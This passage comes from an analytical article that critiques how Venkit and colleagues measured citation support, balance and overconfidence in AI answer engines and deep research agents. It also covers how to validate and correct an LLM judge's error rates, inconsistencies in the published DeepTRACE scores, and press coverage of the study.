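Relevant Statements is a poor match for simplistic writing, since a childish answer can stay on topic throughout. In discussing their results, Venkit and colleagues instead connect the metric to lack of detail (A.I), although their table gives A.I no metric. Relevant Statements doesn't measure detail either, because "Zoos help animals" is relevant to a question about zoos but has no detail. The repository's front page also lists a second paper from the group, on how many of a question's sub-questions an answer covers, which sounds closer to what participants wanted.

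Source Necessity doesn't distinguish a reprint from independent confirmation. If two research groups reach the same result separately, a careful writer would cite both, but the metric treats the second study as unnecessary, just as it would a copy of the first. The metric also doesn't address the complaint about unexplained choices (C.IV), because knowing a source was redundant doesn't explain why the engine picked it.

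The weakest match is between Citation Thoroughness and distrust of source types, because the support matrix does not distinguish a LinkedIn post from a systematic review. If both support a statement, citing either adds equally to the score. An engine that cites six unreliable blogs that all support a claim gets the full score.

Testing source quality properly means rating the cited pages themselves. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 real-world queries, such as factual, argumentative and shopping ones. It uses an LLM judge, calibrated against human labels, to score pages on eight measures, including factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness and the authority of whoever is responsible for the page. An audit meant to assess source quality should use a similar method and treat Citation Thoroughness only as a measure of citation habits.

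### A wrong answer can get a perfect score

None of the eight metrics measures whether the answer is correct. For example, AEE would count the false boxing result in Google's AI Overview as supported and a citation to the satirical post as accurate.

To measure correctness, an auditor needs questions with known answers or experts to read the results. Expert review would suit the expertise queries, because the people who wrote them work in the field. Experts would also recognize true statements that no listed source contains, which AEE can only count as unsupported.

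The metrics can rate a wrong answer above a right one. The right reply to the earlier question about the "theorem of Law dispersion" is that no such theorem exists. Probably no web page says so, in which case AEE would score that reply as 100% unsupported. An engine that pieced together an explanation from real pages about dispersion, and cited each sentence correctly, could score 0% unsupported.

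## Checking the model that does the judging

Seven of AEE's eight metrics depend on labels from the LLM judge. The exception is Uncited Sources, because a script can count the links. If the judge often gets the labels wrong, the scores will be wrong too, even if a program calculates them correctly from those labels.

### The four prompts

The judge works from four prompts, and Venkit and colleagues compared its labels with human ones for two of them:

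| Prompt | What the judge receives | What it returns | Correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The query and the answer | Each sentence, marked as core or filler | Not reported |
| Stance | A debate query and a numbered list of statements | Which statements agree, disagree or are neutral | Not reported |
| Confidence | The query and the answer | One of five levels | 0.72 on 100 answers |
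| Support | The full text of one page and one statement | "Full," "partial" or "none" | 0.62 on 100 checks |

The support prompt matters most, since four metrics use its labels. It doesn't define "full" or "partial," and it doesn't require a reason for the label, so an auditor who disagrees can't see what led to it. It also omits the sentences around the statement, so if the statement is "It also saves cities money," the judge has to infer what "it" refers to. Including the previous sentence in the prompt would fix this.

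The lack of a check on the stance prompt matters more than it seems, because a single opposing statement is enough for an answer to pass as balanced. Suppose an answer has ten statements, all pro, and the judge mislabels 5% of pro statements as con. The judge would mislabel at least one statement, and so pass this one-sided answer, about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

### What the human checks measured

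For each of the two checks, Venkit and colleagues hired two annotators and calculated a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A value of 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. They call 0.72 "substantial" agreement and 0.62 "moderate." They acknowledge that relying on a model to check support limits the framework, but they ran about 80,000 support checks and couldn't afford to pay people to do them all.

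A correlation doesn't show whether the judge is too generous or too strict. If the judge rated every answer one level more confident than the annotators did, the correlation would still be 1. But Overconfident Answer counts only answers at the top level, so the metric would be too high. Comparing how often the judge and the annotators each chose the top level would be more useful.

It's also unclear which model the figures describe. The preprint's main text names GPT-4o as the judge, while its appendix says GPT-4. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit and colleagues name GPT-5 as the default judge but report the same two correlations and sample sizes, and that paper's appendix still says GPT-4. GPT-5 may well be a better judge, but these figures aren't evidence of that.

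### What a correlation of 0.62 can mean

If the support labels are yes or no, the page truly supports the statement in half of the pairs, and the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, then the correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs the judge labels correctly. Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.62 corresponds to 81% agreement.

Unsupported Statements combines several of the judge's labels. When an answer lists four sources, the judge has four chances to wrongly find support for a statement. If it correctly rejects each page 81% of the time and its errors are independent, it correctly rejects all four only 0.81^4, or 43%, of the time, so it would miss more than half of the unsupported statements.

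The opposite error is rarer. If exactly one of the four pages supports a statement, the statement counts as unsupported only if the judge misses that page and correctly rejects the other three. The chance of this is 0.19 × 0.81^3, or about 10%.

Both figures fall as the list of sources gets longer:

| Sources listed | Unsupported statement correctly flagged | Statement with one supporting source wrongly flagged |
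|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 53% | 12% |
| 4 | 43% | 10% |
| 8 | 19% | 4% |
| 18 | 2% | 0.5% |

An engine can therefore improve its score just by listing more pages. If two engines each leave 30% of their statements unsupported and have exactly one supporting source for each of the rest, the one that lists three sources would score 25% on Unsupported Statements, and the one that lists eight would score 9%. This matters little for the three engines in the preprint, which listed between 3.4 and 4.0 sources on average. It could matter a lot in *DeepTRACE*, where the averages for deep research agents range from 3.6 to 57.2.

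### How far the assumptions hold

The even split is probably wrong, but that changes little. Citation Accuracy and Citation Thoroughness have the same numerator, so combining them with the average numbers of citations and sources gives an estimate of the share of pairs the judge labeled as supported. That share is about a third for all three engines in the preprint. If the 100 checks had the same mix, a correlation of 0.62 would mean about 84% agreement, and the judge would flag about 49% of unsupported statements instead of 43%.

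The small sample matters more, because with 100 checks the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.48 to 0.73. Under the original assumptions, the judge could be flagging from 30% to 56% of unsupported statements.

The assumption of equal errors in both directions makes the biggest difference. These three judges would all have a correlation of 0.62 on an evenly split sample:

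| | Balanced judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported pairs it accepts | 81% | 56% | 100% |
| Unsupported pairs it rejects | 81% | 100% | 56% |
| Unsupported statements it flags (four sources) | 43% | 100% | 10% |
| Statements with one supporting source that it wrongly flags | 10% | 44% | 0% |

The published correlation is consistent with either the strict judge, which would make an engine look much worse than it is, or the lenient one, which would miss nearly all of its unsupported statements.

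The judge's errors clearly aren't independent across long source lists. If they were, a judge that wrongly accepted 19% of unsupporting pages would find support for practically every statement when given as many sources as YouChat's deep research mode listed. Yet *DeepTRACE* reports that 74.6% of YouChat's statements were unsupported. With independent errors, the judge could have wrongly accepted only about one page in 200 to produce a score that high, even if every statement really was unsupported.

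A likely explanation is that most pages on a long list have nothing to do with a given statement, so they are easy to reject. Errors would then fall mostly on the few pages about the same subject. The same error may also recur across pages, since a judge that misreads a press release will probably misread its reprints. If the balanced judge always made the same mistake on all four pages, it would flag 81% of unsupported statements, not 43%. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the bias but is not reliable enough to correct a published score.

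The calculation also assumes yes-or-no labels, but Venkit and colleagues don't report whether the human check used two labels or the prompt's three. If it used three, there is no simple way to turn 0.62 into a percentage of agreement.

### Pages the judge never reads

AEE drops the roughly 15% of web addresses that its page reader can't open. If supporting sources fail as often as others, even a perfect judge would wrongly flag about 15% of the statements that have only one supporting source. With the balanced judge and four sources, these dropped pages raise the rate of wrong flags from 10% to about 18%.

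Dropping pages that don't open can also make an engine look better, because some have made-up addresses rather than paywalls. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 5% to 18% of the web addresses that models cited didn't open, and the models had made up 3% to 13% of the addresses they cited. A made-up address is about the worst citation an engine can give, but AEE would leave it out of Citation Accuracy.

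An auditor should open the failed addresses, or at least a sample of them, by hand. A page that never existed should count as a wrong citation, but a paywalled page should stay unverified until someone with a subscription reads it.

Cutting long pages short to save money would cause a similar problem. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn that checking only the beginning of a passage makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is. AEE's prompt avoids this by including the full text.

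### How well other judges do

The largest comparison of human and model judgments here comes from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams submitted systems that answer questions with citations. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o each label whether the cited passage fully, partially or did not support the sentence in 6,742 pairs. The human and GPT-4o labels matched 56% of the time.

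Much of the disagreement involved partial support:

| Label | Human judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 41% | 46% |
| Partial support | 25% | 36% |
| No support | 35% | 18% |

These totals suggest counting only full support as yes in AEE's yes-or-no matrix. The share of supported pairs is then 41% for the humans and 46% for GPT-4o. If partial support also counts as yes, the shares are 65% and 82%. The totals are much closer under the first rule, although the humans and GPT-4o could still disagree about which pairs are supported. An auditor could report the scores under both rules to show how much the choice matters.

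The human judges sometimes made mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human judges without seeing either label. On the pairs the original judges had labeled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. Some human judges missed text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence or gave partial credit because the passage was on the same theme.

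GPT-4o was the more lenient judge in that test, but Goo and colleagues found it strict on scientific claims. On 208 human-labeled pairs, it accepted only 46% of the supported claims and rejected 92% of the unsupported ones. The same model can be lenient on one task and strict on another, so an auditor can't assume that error rates from another study will apply.

Goo and colleagues also ran five automatic checkers on the same answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. Of the citations that one checker flagged, another accepted 60% to 80%. A difference between two published audits may therefore come from the checkers rather than the engines.

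Newer models vary in quality as judges, and paying more doesn't guarantee a better one. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 claim-citation pairs, many with deliberate errors. For factual support, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. On another measure of accuracy, the judges' confidence intervals all overlapped, so the test couldn't show that any judge was better than the rest. But judges with similar overall accuracy differed in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones.

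Some results are much better. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three recent models agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of 101 claims. Two humans who both labeled the same 49 claims agreed on 88% of them, so there may be little room for a judge to improve on that task. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge agreed with each of two annotators on about 90% of 70 medical claims. In every disagreement, the judge found less support than the annotator did. That judge compared each claim with a short quotation, which is easier than searching a whole web page.

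Long reports on scientific questions seem harder to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found that experts and a judge model agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. When they disagreed, the model was usually more lenient.

A mediocre judge can still be useful for ranking. In the TREC study, GPT-4o and the humans agreed on only 56% of the individual labels but ranked the 45 submissions similarly. But an auditor who reports that a third of an engine's statements are unsupported needs that percentage to be accurate as well as the ranking.

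### How to validate a judge

An auditor can measure a judge's errors for each engine as follows:

1. **Sample from the engine's own answers.** For Citation Accuracy, draw about 200 citations at random. Pairing statements with unrelated pages would make the test too easy. Goo and colleagues set a threshold that caught 90% of unsupported citations on easy examples like these, and it caught only 37% of realistic ones.
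2. **Have two people label every pair.** Give them the same page text and the same definitions as the judge, including how to treat partial support. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) is a good model for this, with three annotators for each of 200 samples per task.
3. **Hide the judge's labels.** When the TREC annotators could see GPT-4o's label, agreement rose from 56% to 72%. The topics were different, so this may not all be the effect of seeing the label, but hiding it costs nothing.
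4. **Settle the disagreements.** Report how often the two people agreed before discussing them, since this shows how clear the task is.
5. **Report both error rates.** Sensitivity is the share of truly supported pairs that the judge accepts. Specificity is the share of truly unsupported pairs that it rejects.

At $25 an hour, the rate Venkit and colleagues paid, and five minutes per check, this would cost about $830 per engine.

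Unsupported Statements needs its own sample. The annotators should compare each statement with every listed page and decide whether any page supports it. This takes longer, but it measures the judge's errors on whole statements without assuming that its errors on different pages are independent.

### Correcting the score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

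θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of pairs the judge accepted, q₁ and q₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and θ is the estimated true share. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of an engine's 1,000 citations, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 81%. The corrected Citation Accuracy is (0.60 + 0.81 − 1) / 0.62, or 66%.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the two error rates are themselves estimates. The approximate variance is:

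[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In this formula, n is the number of citations the judge labeled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly unsupported and supported pairs in the human sample. With 100 pairs of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Using 200 human labels without the judge would give a smaller margin, about 7 points.

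A simpler method does better when the human sample comes from the same engine. The auditor has people check 100 citations that the judge accepted and 100 that it rejected. In this example, they would find support for about 89% of the first group and 31% of the second. Weighting these rates by the shares of all citations that the judge accepted and rejected gives 0.60 × 0.89 + 0.40 × 0.31, which is also about 66%.

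| Method | Citation Accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, no correction | 60% | ±3 points, but biased |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | 66% | ±10 points |
| 200 human labels only | 66% | ±7 points |
| Human labels weighted by the judge's totals | 66% | ±5 points |

These margins are calculated as if citations were independent. Citations in the same answer often share a source or a mistake, so the real margins will be somewhat wider. Repeatedly resampling whole answers, a method called the bootstrap, accounts for this.

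A judge's error rates on one engine may not apply to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions and measured each judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than guessing. One judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers and only 0.09 on the second's. Applying one set of error rates to both models could make the worse one appear better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

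An audit of three engines therefore needs three human-labeled samples, about 600 labels in total for Citation Accuracy alone. Even with those labels and the best method in the table, a gap of less than about 8 points between two engines could be due to chance.

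## Reading the published scores

Venkit and colleagues have published scores twice, for three answer engines in the 2024 preprint and mostly for deep research agents in *DeepTRACE* (2025). They didn't correct either set for the judge's errors, so a gap between two engines could come from the judge even when it's too large to be chance. Several of the *DeepTRACE* scores also contradict one another, which judge error can't explain because the metrics share the same labels.

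### The 303 questions

Both sets of scores use the same 303 questions. Venkit and colleagues selected them by hand from the queries participants asked in the sessions, removing duplicates and close paraphrases. The questions include 168 debate queries and 135 expertise queries, such as "What are the most relevant models used in computational hydrology?"

More than half of the test therefore consists of leading questions about contested issues, surely a larger share than in everyday searching. Six of the eight metrics combine both kinds of query, and neither paper reports separate scores for each kind. We therefore can't tell whether an engine leaves more statements unsupported on subjects like hydrology than on contested issues like zoos. Anyone repeating the audit should report a separate score for each kind of query.

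The size of the set also suggests that the hover and click counts, which come from 82 answer engine searches, cover only about a quarter of what participants asked.

### Where the thresholds come from

The team rates each score as acceptable, borderline or problematic:

| Metric | Acceptable | Borderline | Problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Sided Answer | Below 20% | 20–40% | 40% or more |
| Overconfident Answer | Below 20% | 20–40% | 40% or more |
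| Relevant Statements | 90% or more | 70–90% | Below 70% |
| Uncited Sources | Below 5% | 5–10% | 10% or more |
| Unsupported Statements | Below 10% | 10–25% | 25% or more |
| Source Necessity | 80% or more | 60–80% | Below 60% |
| Citation Accuracy | 90% or more | 50–90% | Below 50% |
| Citation Thoroughness | 50% or more | 20–50% | Below 20% |

The researchers set these cutoffs using their own judgment. They write that the participants' comments guided their choices, but no participant named a percentage, and nobody tested the point at which users stop trusting an engine. They describe the cutoffs as a balance between practicality and high standards, and expect them to become stricter as the products improve.

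The cutoffs aren't even consistent within the papers. In the appendix to *DeepTRACE*, Venkit and colleagues write that leaving more than 25% of sources uncited is problematic, but the table beside the text gives the cutoff as 10%.

The ratings also group together widely different scores. An engine with half of its citations wrong and an engine with one in nine wrong are both rated borderline on Citation Accuracy, so it's better to quote the percentage than the rating.

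### The 2024 scores

These scores come from the preprint and describe the engines as they were in August 2024. The letter A marks a score as acceptable, B as borderline and P as problematic.

| | You.com | Bing Chat | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per answer | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Statements per answer | 13.9 | 10.5 | 18.8 |
| Citations per statement | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| One-Sided Answer | 51.6% (P) | 48.7% (P) | 83.4% (P) |
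| Overconfident Answer | 19.4% (A) | 29.5% (B) | 81.6% (P) |
| Relevant Statements | 75.5% (B) | 79.3% (B) | 82.0% (B) |
| Uncited Sources | 1.1% (A) | 36.2% (P) | 8.4% (B) |
| Unsupported Statements | 30.8% (P) | 23.1% (B) | 31.6% (P) |
| Source Necessity | 69.0% (B) | 50.4% (P) | 68.9% (B) |
| Citation Accuracy | 68.3% (B) | 65.8% (B) | 49.0% (P) |
| Citation Thoroughness | 24.4% (B) | 20.5% (B) | 23.0% (B) |

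Only two of the 24 scores are acceptable, and both belong to You.com. One of them only just qualifies.

The unsupported statements, which retrieval was supposed to prevent, probably matter most to a reader. A typical Perplexity answer had about 15 relevant statements, and about five of them had no support in any listed source. A typical Bing Chat answer had about eight, two of them unsupported.

Venkit and colleagues were surprised that the engines often cited the wrong source even when another listed source supported the statement. About a third of the citations on You.com and Bing Chat, and about half on Perplexity, pointed to a page that didn't support the statement.

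Perplexity was also the most one-sided engine, although its answers were the longest. A longer answer has more room for the other side. It also gives the judge more chances to mislabel a sentence as opposing and pass the answer by mistake. Both effects should have helped Perplexity's score, so length doesn't produce balance.

Perplexity's overconfidence score adds little to its score for one-sided answers, because its language got the top confidence rating in more than 90% of answers, whatever the question. Nearly every one-sided answer therefore also counted as overconfident (81.6 out of 83.4, or 98%). The share was 61% for Bing Chat and 38% for You.com, which both used less confident language on debate queries than on expertise queries.

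### Which gaps are larger than chance

The preprint has no margins of error, but for the debate metrics we can calculate them. If a share p of n answers is one-sided, its standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 168 debate queries, this is 2.9 percentage points for Perplexity and 3.9 for each of the other two. The standard error of a gap between two engines is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

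| Comparison | Gap in one-sided answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and You.com | 31.8 points | 4.8 | 22 to 41 |
| You.com and Bing Chat | 2.9 points | 5.5 | −8 to 14 |

Perplexity clearly gave one-sided answers more often than You.com. The gap between You.com and Bing Chat could easily be due to chance. All three engines got the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more precise, but that requires the label for each answer.

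You.com's acceptable rating for overconfidence is just as uncertain. Its score of 19.4% is just below the 20% cutoff, and the 95% interval is about 13% to 25%.

Most of the other metrics are shares within each answer. If the team averaged them over 303 answers, the same formula gives the largest possible standard error for each metric. On Unsupported Statements, Bing Chat beats You.com by 7.7 points, with a standard error of at most 3.6, so chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain the gap, though the judge might. On Citation Accuracy, Perplexity trails Bing Chat by 16.8 points, with a standard error of at most 4.0, while You.com and Bing Chat are too close to rank.

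The percentages also show that the team didn't score all 168 debate queries. On You.com, 86 one-sided answers out of 168 would be 51.2% and 87 would be 51.8%, so no whole number of answers gives the published 51.6%. The other two engines' rates don't fit 168 either. The largest totals that fit both debate metrics are 155 answers for You.com, 156 for Bing Chat and 163 for Perplexity. Probably some answers failed to load or an engine declined to answer. Using these smaller totals barely changes the standard errors. Venkit and colleagues don't mention any missing answers, but refusals would be worth knowing about.

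### Perplexity listed more sources in the sessions

In the user study, Perplexity always listed five sources and left about half of them uncited, but in the automated test it listed 3.4 on average and left 8.4% uncited. The rates for the other two engines barely changed. Bing Chat left 38% of its sources uncited in the user study and 36% in the test, and YouChat cited nearly all of its sources in both.

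Perplexity may have changed its product between the two, or the team's script may have missed some of the sources on Perplexity's page, especially ones the answer didn't cite. If the script missed sources, Perplexity's score for Uncited Sources is too good and its score for Unsupported Statements is too bad, because a missing source might have supported a statement. Comparing a few saved answers with screenshots would show whether this happened, and anyone writing a new script should make the same comparison before scoring anything.

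### The 2025 scores

In the main table of *DeepTRACE*, dated 27 August 2025, Venkit and colleagues cover five systems in the category of deep research agents, plus GPT-5's ordinary web search:

| | GPT-5 deep research | YouChat deep research | Perplexity deep research | Copilot Think Deeper | Gemini deep research | GPT-5 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per answer | 18.3 | 57.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 33.2 | 13.5 |
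| Statements per answer | 141.6 | 52.7 | 30.1 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 34.9 |
| Citations per statement | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One-Sided Answer | 54.7% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% | 69.7% |
| Overconfident Answer | 15.2% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 16.4% |
| Relevant Statements | 87.5% | 45.5% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 41.1% |
| Uncited Sources | 0.0% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 32.6% | 14.5% | 51.7% |
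| Unsupported Statements | 12.5% | 74.6% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 53.6% | 58.9% |
| Source Necessity | 87.5% | 63.2% | 5.5% | 31.2% | 33.1% | 32.8% |
| Citation Accuracy | 79.1% | 72.3% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 50.3% | 31.4% |
| Citation Thoroughness | 87.5% | 83.5% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 27.1% | 17.9% |

Ten of these 48 scores are acceptable, and six of the ten are for overconfidence. Every system is problematic on one-sidedness.

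The appendix gives an example of a one-sided report. Asked why we should not ban bottled water, GPT-5's deep research mode wrote sections on the environment, health and the economy, all arguing against a ban. It cited a university where plastic waste rose 8.5% after a ban because students bought other bottled drinks. It also wrote that the environmental impact of bottled water, "while real, is relatively modest." An answer with a concession like this could be scored as balanced or one-sided, depending on how the judge labels that one sentence.

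The published scores don't support Venkit and colleagues' conclusion that deep research agents "improve balance" over answer engines. Perplexity's rate of one-sided answers fell from 83.4% for its 2024 answer engine to 63.1% in deep research mode, but YouChat's rose from 51.6% to 63.1% and Copilot's from 48.7% to 94.8%. GPT-5, the best agent, isn't measurably better than You.com or Bing Chat were in 2024.

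The evidence that deep research modes reduce overconfidence is weaker than Perplexity's fall from 81.6% to 5.6% suggests. GPT-5 scores almost the same in ordinary search (16.4%) as in deep research (15.2%), and this is the only comparison of the two modes from the same company and the same table. The lower scores may instead reflect newer models, or the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as the default judge, since a new judge could give the top confidence rating less often.

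### The older engines' scores seem to be from 2024

*DeepTRACE* also reports scores for You.com, Bing Chat and Perplexity as ordinary answer engines, with the same date of August 2025. The scores that Venkit and colleagues describe in detail match those in the preprint. In both papers, Perplexity gives one-sided answers to 83% of debate queries and averages 18.8 statements per answer. Bing Chat lists an average of 4.0 sources, leaves over a third of them uncited, and needs only about half of them.

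Testing the products again a year later would be unlikely to produce the same average length to one decimal place, so the team most likely reused the 2024 scores. That would be reasonable if the scores were labeled as such, but nothing in the text indicates it, and a reader would take them for results from 2025.

If the answer engine scores are old, the paper's main comparison is also weaker, because it would be comparing answer engines from August 2024 with deep research agents from August 2025, probably scored by different judges.

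The number of systems is also unclear. Venkit and colleagues report nine systems and 2,727 answers (303 × 9), which matches the six columns above plus the three older engines. But they also report that answer engines left 23% to 47% of statements unsupported, and none of the three older engines exceeds 32%. Press reports attribute the 47% to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which would be a tenth system and bring the total to 3,030 answers.

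The total also comes to nine using the method section, which counts "GPT 4.5/5" as one of four answer engines and names five deep research agents, though it gives their number as four. If the three older engines are reused, only six or seven of the systems were new in 2025.

### Scores that contradict one another

The metrics all come from the same two matrices, so they constrain each other. Perplexity's deep research column is the clearest case where they don't fit:

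1. An average report has 30.1 statements, and 22.5% of them are relevant. That makes 6.8 relevant statements.
2. Of these, 97.5% are unsupported. That leaves 0.17 supported statements per report, or about one in every six reports.
3. At 0.2 citations per statement, a report has about six citations. With a Citation Accuracy of 58%, about 3.5 of them point to a source that supports the statement.

A citation can be accurate only if its statement has support. So 0.17 supported statements could have at most 1.3 accurate citations, not 3.5, even if each statement cited all 7.7 listed sources.

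The same check works for the other systems. Source Necessity adds a second one, since it should never take more sources than there are statements to support. These are the averages per answer that the published scores imply:

| | Supported relevant statements | Accurate citations | Sources counted as necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 108 | 157 | 16 |
| YouChat deep research | 6.1 | 30 | 36 |
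| Perplexity deep research | 0.17 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.5 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemini deep research | 1.4 | 2.4 | 11 |
| GPT-5 search | 5.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Copilot also fails the first check, because half a statement citing all 3.6 sources would give 1.7 accurate citations, not 6.8. YouChat, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini fail the second check. For example, YouChat supposedly needs 36 sources to support six statements. All three engines in the 2024 table pass both checks.

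This arithmetic is approximate because it multiplies averages, which a few unusually long reports could distort, and because the published citation rates are rounded to one decimal place. But neither problem seems likely to explain the gap between 0.17 supported statements and the number needed for 3.5 accurate citations.

One possible explanation is that Unsupported Statements leaves out sentences the judge labels as filler, while the citation metrics count every sentence. The numbers could fit if most of the well-supported sentences in these reports were labeled as filler. That would be odd, because according to the judge's prompt, a sentence with a citation is almost always relevant. It would also mean that the 97.5% describes about seven sentences in a report of thirty.

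The relevance scores look suspicious. In 2024 the judge found 75% to 82% of statements relevant, but for Gemini's deep research mode the figure is 12.4%, or about three sentences in a report of 24. Twenty-four sentences is also surprisingly short for a deep research report, hardly longer than an ordinary Perplexity answer in 2024. The script may have captured only part of the page, such as an introduction.

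YouChat's 36 necessary sources may have a different cause. The program may have wrongly counted every source that supports at least one statement, as one of the vertex cover calculations would. YouChat's citation scores imply about 37 pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, which would be enough for 36 such sources.

### GPT-5's repeated numbers

GPT-5's deep research mode has by far the best scores, and Venkit and colleagues present them as evidence that "near-ideal reliability across multiple dimensions is achievable." Its column passes both checks above. Strangely, though, Relevant Statements, Source Necessity and Citation Thoroughness are all 87.5%, and Unsupported Statements is 12.5%, exactly 100% minus 87.5%. These four metrics have different numerators and denominators, and Venkit and colleagues don't comment on the match.

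In the column for GPT-5's ordinary search, Relevant Statements (41.1%) and Unsupported Statements (58.9%) also add up to exactly 100%. They shouldn't, because the first is a share of all statements and the second is a share of the relevant ones. They don't add up to 100% in any column from either year except the two for GPT-5. It looks as though someone calculated one row from the other in those two columns, in which case at least one of the rows is wrong, and there's no way to tell which.

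GPT-5's debate scores are also inconsistent with each other. The table lists its one-sided rate as 54.67%, with one more decimal place than any other score, and its overconfident rate as 15.2%. No set of 168 or fewer answers can produce both rates. The team might have scored the two metrics on different sets of answers, but for each of the other five systems, a single set could produce both scores.

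Gemini's Citation Accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The text calls the score problematic, which matches 40.3%, since 50.3% would be borderline. The abstract's range of 40–80% for deep research systems also fits the lower number, but either number could be the typo.

The 97.5% and GPT-5's good scores aren't safe to quote without the answers behind them, though none of this shows that deep research agents are well grounded. The rates of one-sided answers are somewhat safer to quote, except perhaps GPT-5's, because they don't depend on the source text or the relevance labels.

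### Did Think Deeper search the web?

Copilot's column covers Think Deeper, a mode in which Copilot spends longer reasoning before it answers. This mode may not belong in a test of deep research agents. In February 2025, Windows Latest's *Copilot Think Deeper* (2025) reported that the mode had no internet connection and that Microsoft had confirmed web search was coming. A system with no connection can't retrieve sources, so testing its citations would be meaningless.

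Think Deeper probably had web access by August, since it listed an average of 3.6 sources per answer in the test and could hardly have done that without searching at least some of the time. Microsoft advertises "real-time information" on an undated product page, *Think Deeper*, but that is marketing copy and doesn't show when search was added.

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit and colleagues tested Copilot's Think Deeper feature, which they call "Copilot(DR)" in the text, where DR stands for deep research. Microsoft's deep research product was a separate feature called Deep Research, which came to consumer Copilot on 4 April 2025, according to a blog post from Tabbit, which makes a competing browser. Deep Research split a question into steps, searched several sources and returned a structured report with citations.

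This may explain some of its scores. A mode built for reasoning can write many sentences of its own argument from a few pages, which AEE would count as unsupported. Even without the contradictions in the column, the 90.2% is therefore poor evidence of how Copilot's actual Deep Research feature handled its sources.

### How the press reported it

New Scientist covered *DeepTRACE* in September 2025, and many other outlets repeated the paper's figures. A third of the statements in AI search answers were unsupported, but headlines usually reported this as a third of the answers.

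The full headline of BroBible's *Study* mistakenly refers to about a third of "answers" rather than statements. It also mentions "reliable sources," although AEE doesn't rate whether a source is reliable. Fabbri's *One-third Of AI Search Answers Contain Unsupported Claims, Study Finds* also replaces statements with answers, and reports that GPT-4.5 gave unsupported claims in 47% of responses. Lifeboat Foundation's repost of *A new study finds AI tools are often unreliable, overconfident and one-sided* correctly refers to a third of the statements.

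You.com's answers had about ten relevant statements each, and 30.8% of statements were unsupported. If each statement had the same independent chance of being unsupported, about 97% of answers would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.692^10). Unsupported statements probably cluster in some answers, so the true share would be lower, but it is likely to be well above a third. In this respect, the headlines made the engines look better than the scores do.

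Another problem with the "third" is that it comes from You.com and Perplexity as ordinary answer engines, so newspapers and websites were probably reporting scores from August 2024 as news in September 2025. It doesn't describe the deep research agents, whose scores range from 12.5% to 97.5%.

Some outlets also overstated the human checks. The audit used human labels only to test how well the judge, an existing model, agreed with people, not to train it or verify the scores. The news site iHLS writes that human reviewers verified the results for accuracy. Particle.news' *Audit Finds AI Search Frequently Makes Unsupported Claims* describes the judge as a model trained on more than 100 examples that people had labeled.

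### What companies and outside experts replied

BroBible reports that OpenAI, You.com, Microsoft and Google either declined to comment or didn't respond, and that Perplexity declined to comment but disagreed with the methodology. According to Particle.news, a weaker source because it only summarizes other coverage, Perplexity objected to the choice of default model.

Perplexity's objection is valid if changing the model changes the scores, which the paper doesn't test. But the default model is still worth auditing, since many people never change it. A better audit would test the default and one or two alternatives, and record which model wrote each answer. The objection also doesn't explain the 97.5%, because no choice of model would make the column's numbers consistent.

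"We were definitely surprised to see that," lead author Narayanan Venkit told New Scientist about that score, as Fabbri reports. Felix Simon of the University of Oxford called the paper "interesting evidence" on a problem that users and earlier studies had often raised, and hoped it would spur improvements. According to Particle.news, other researchers were concerned about the use of a language model to label the answers and about the statistical validation. Both are fair criticisms of the scores above.

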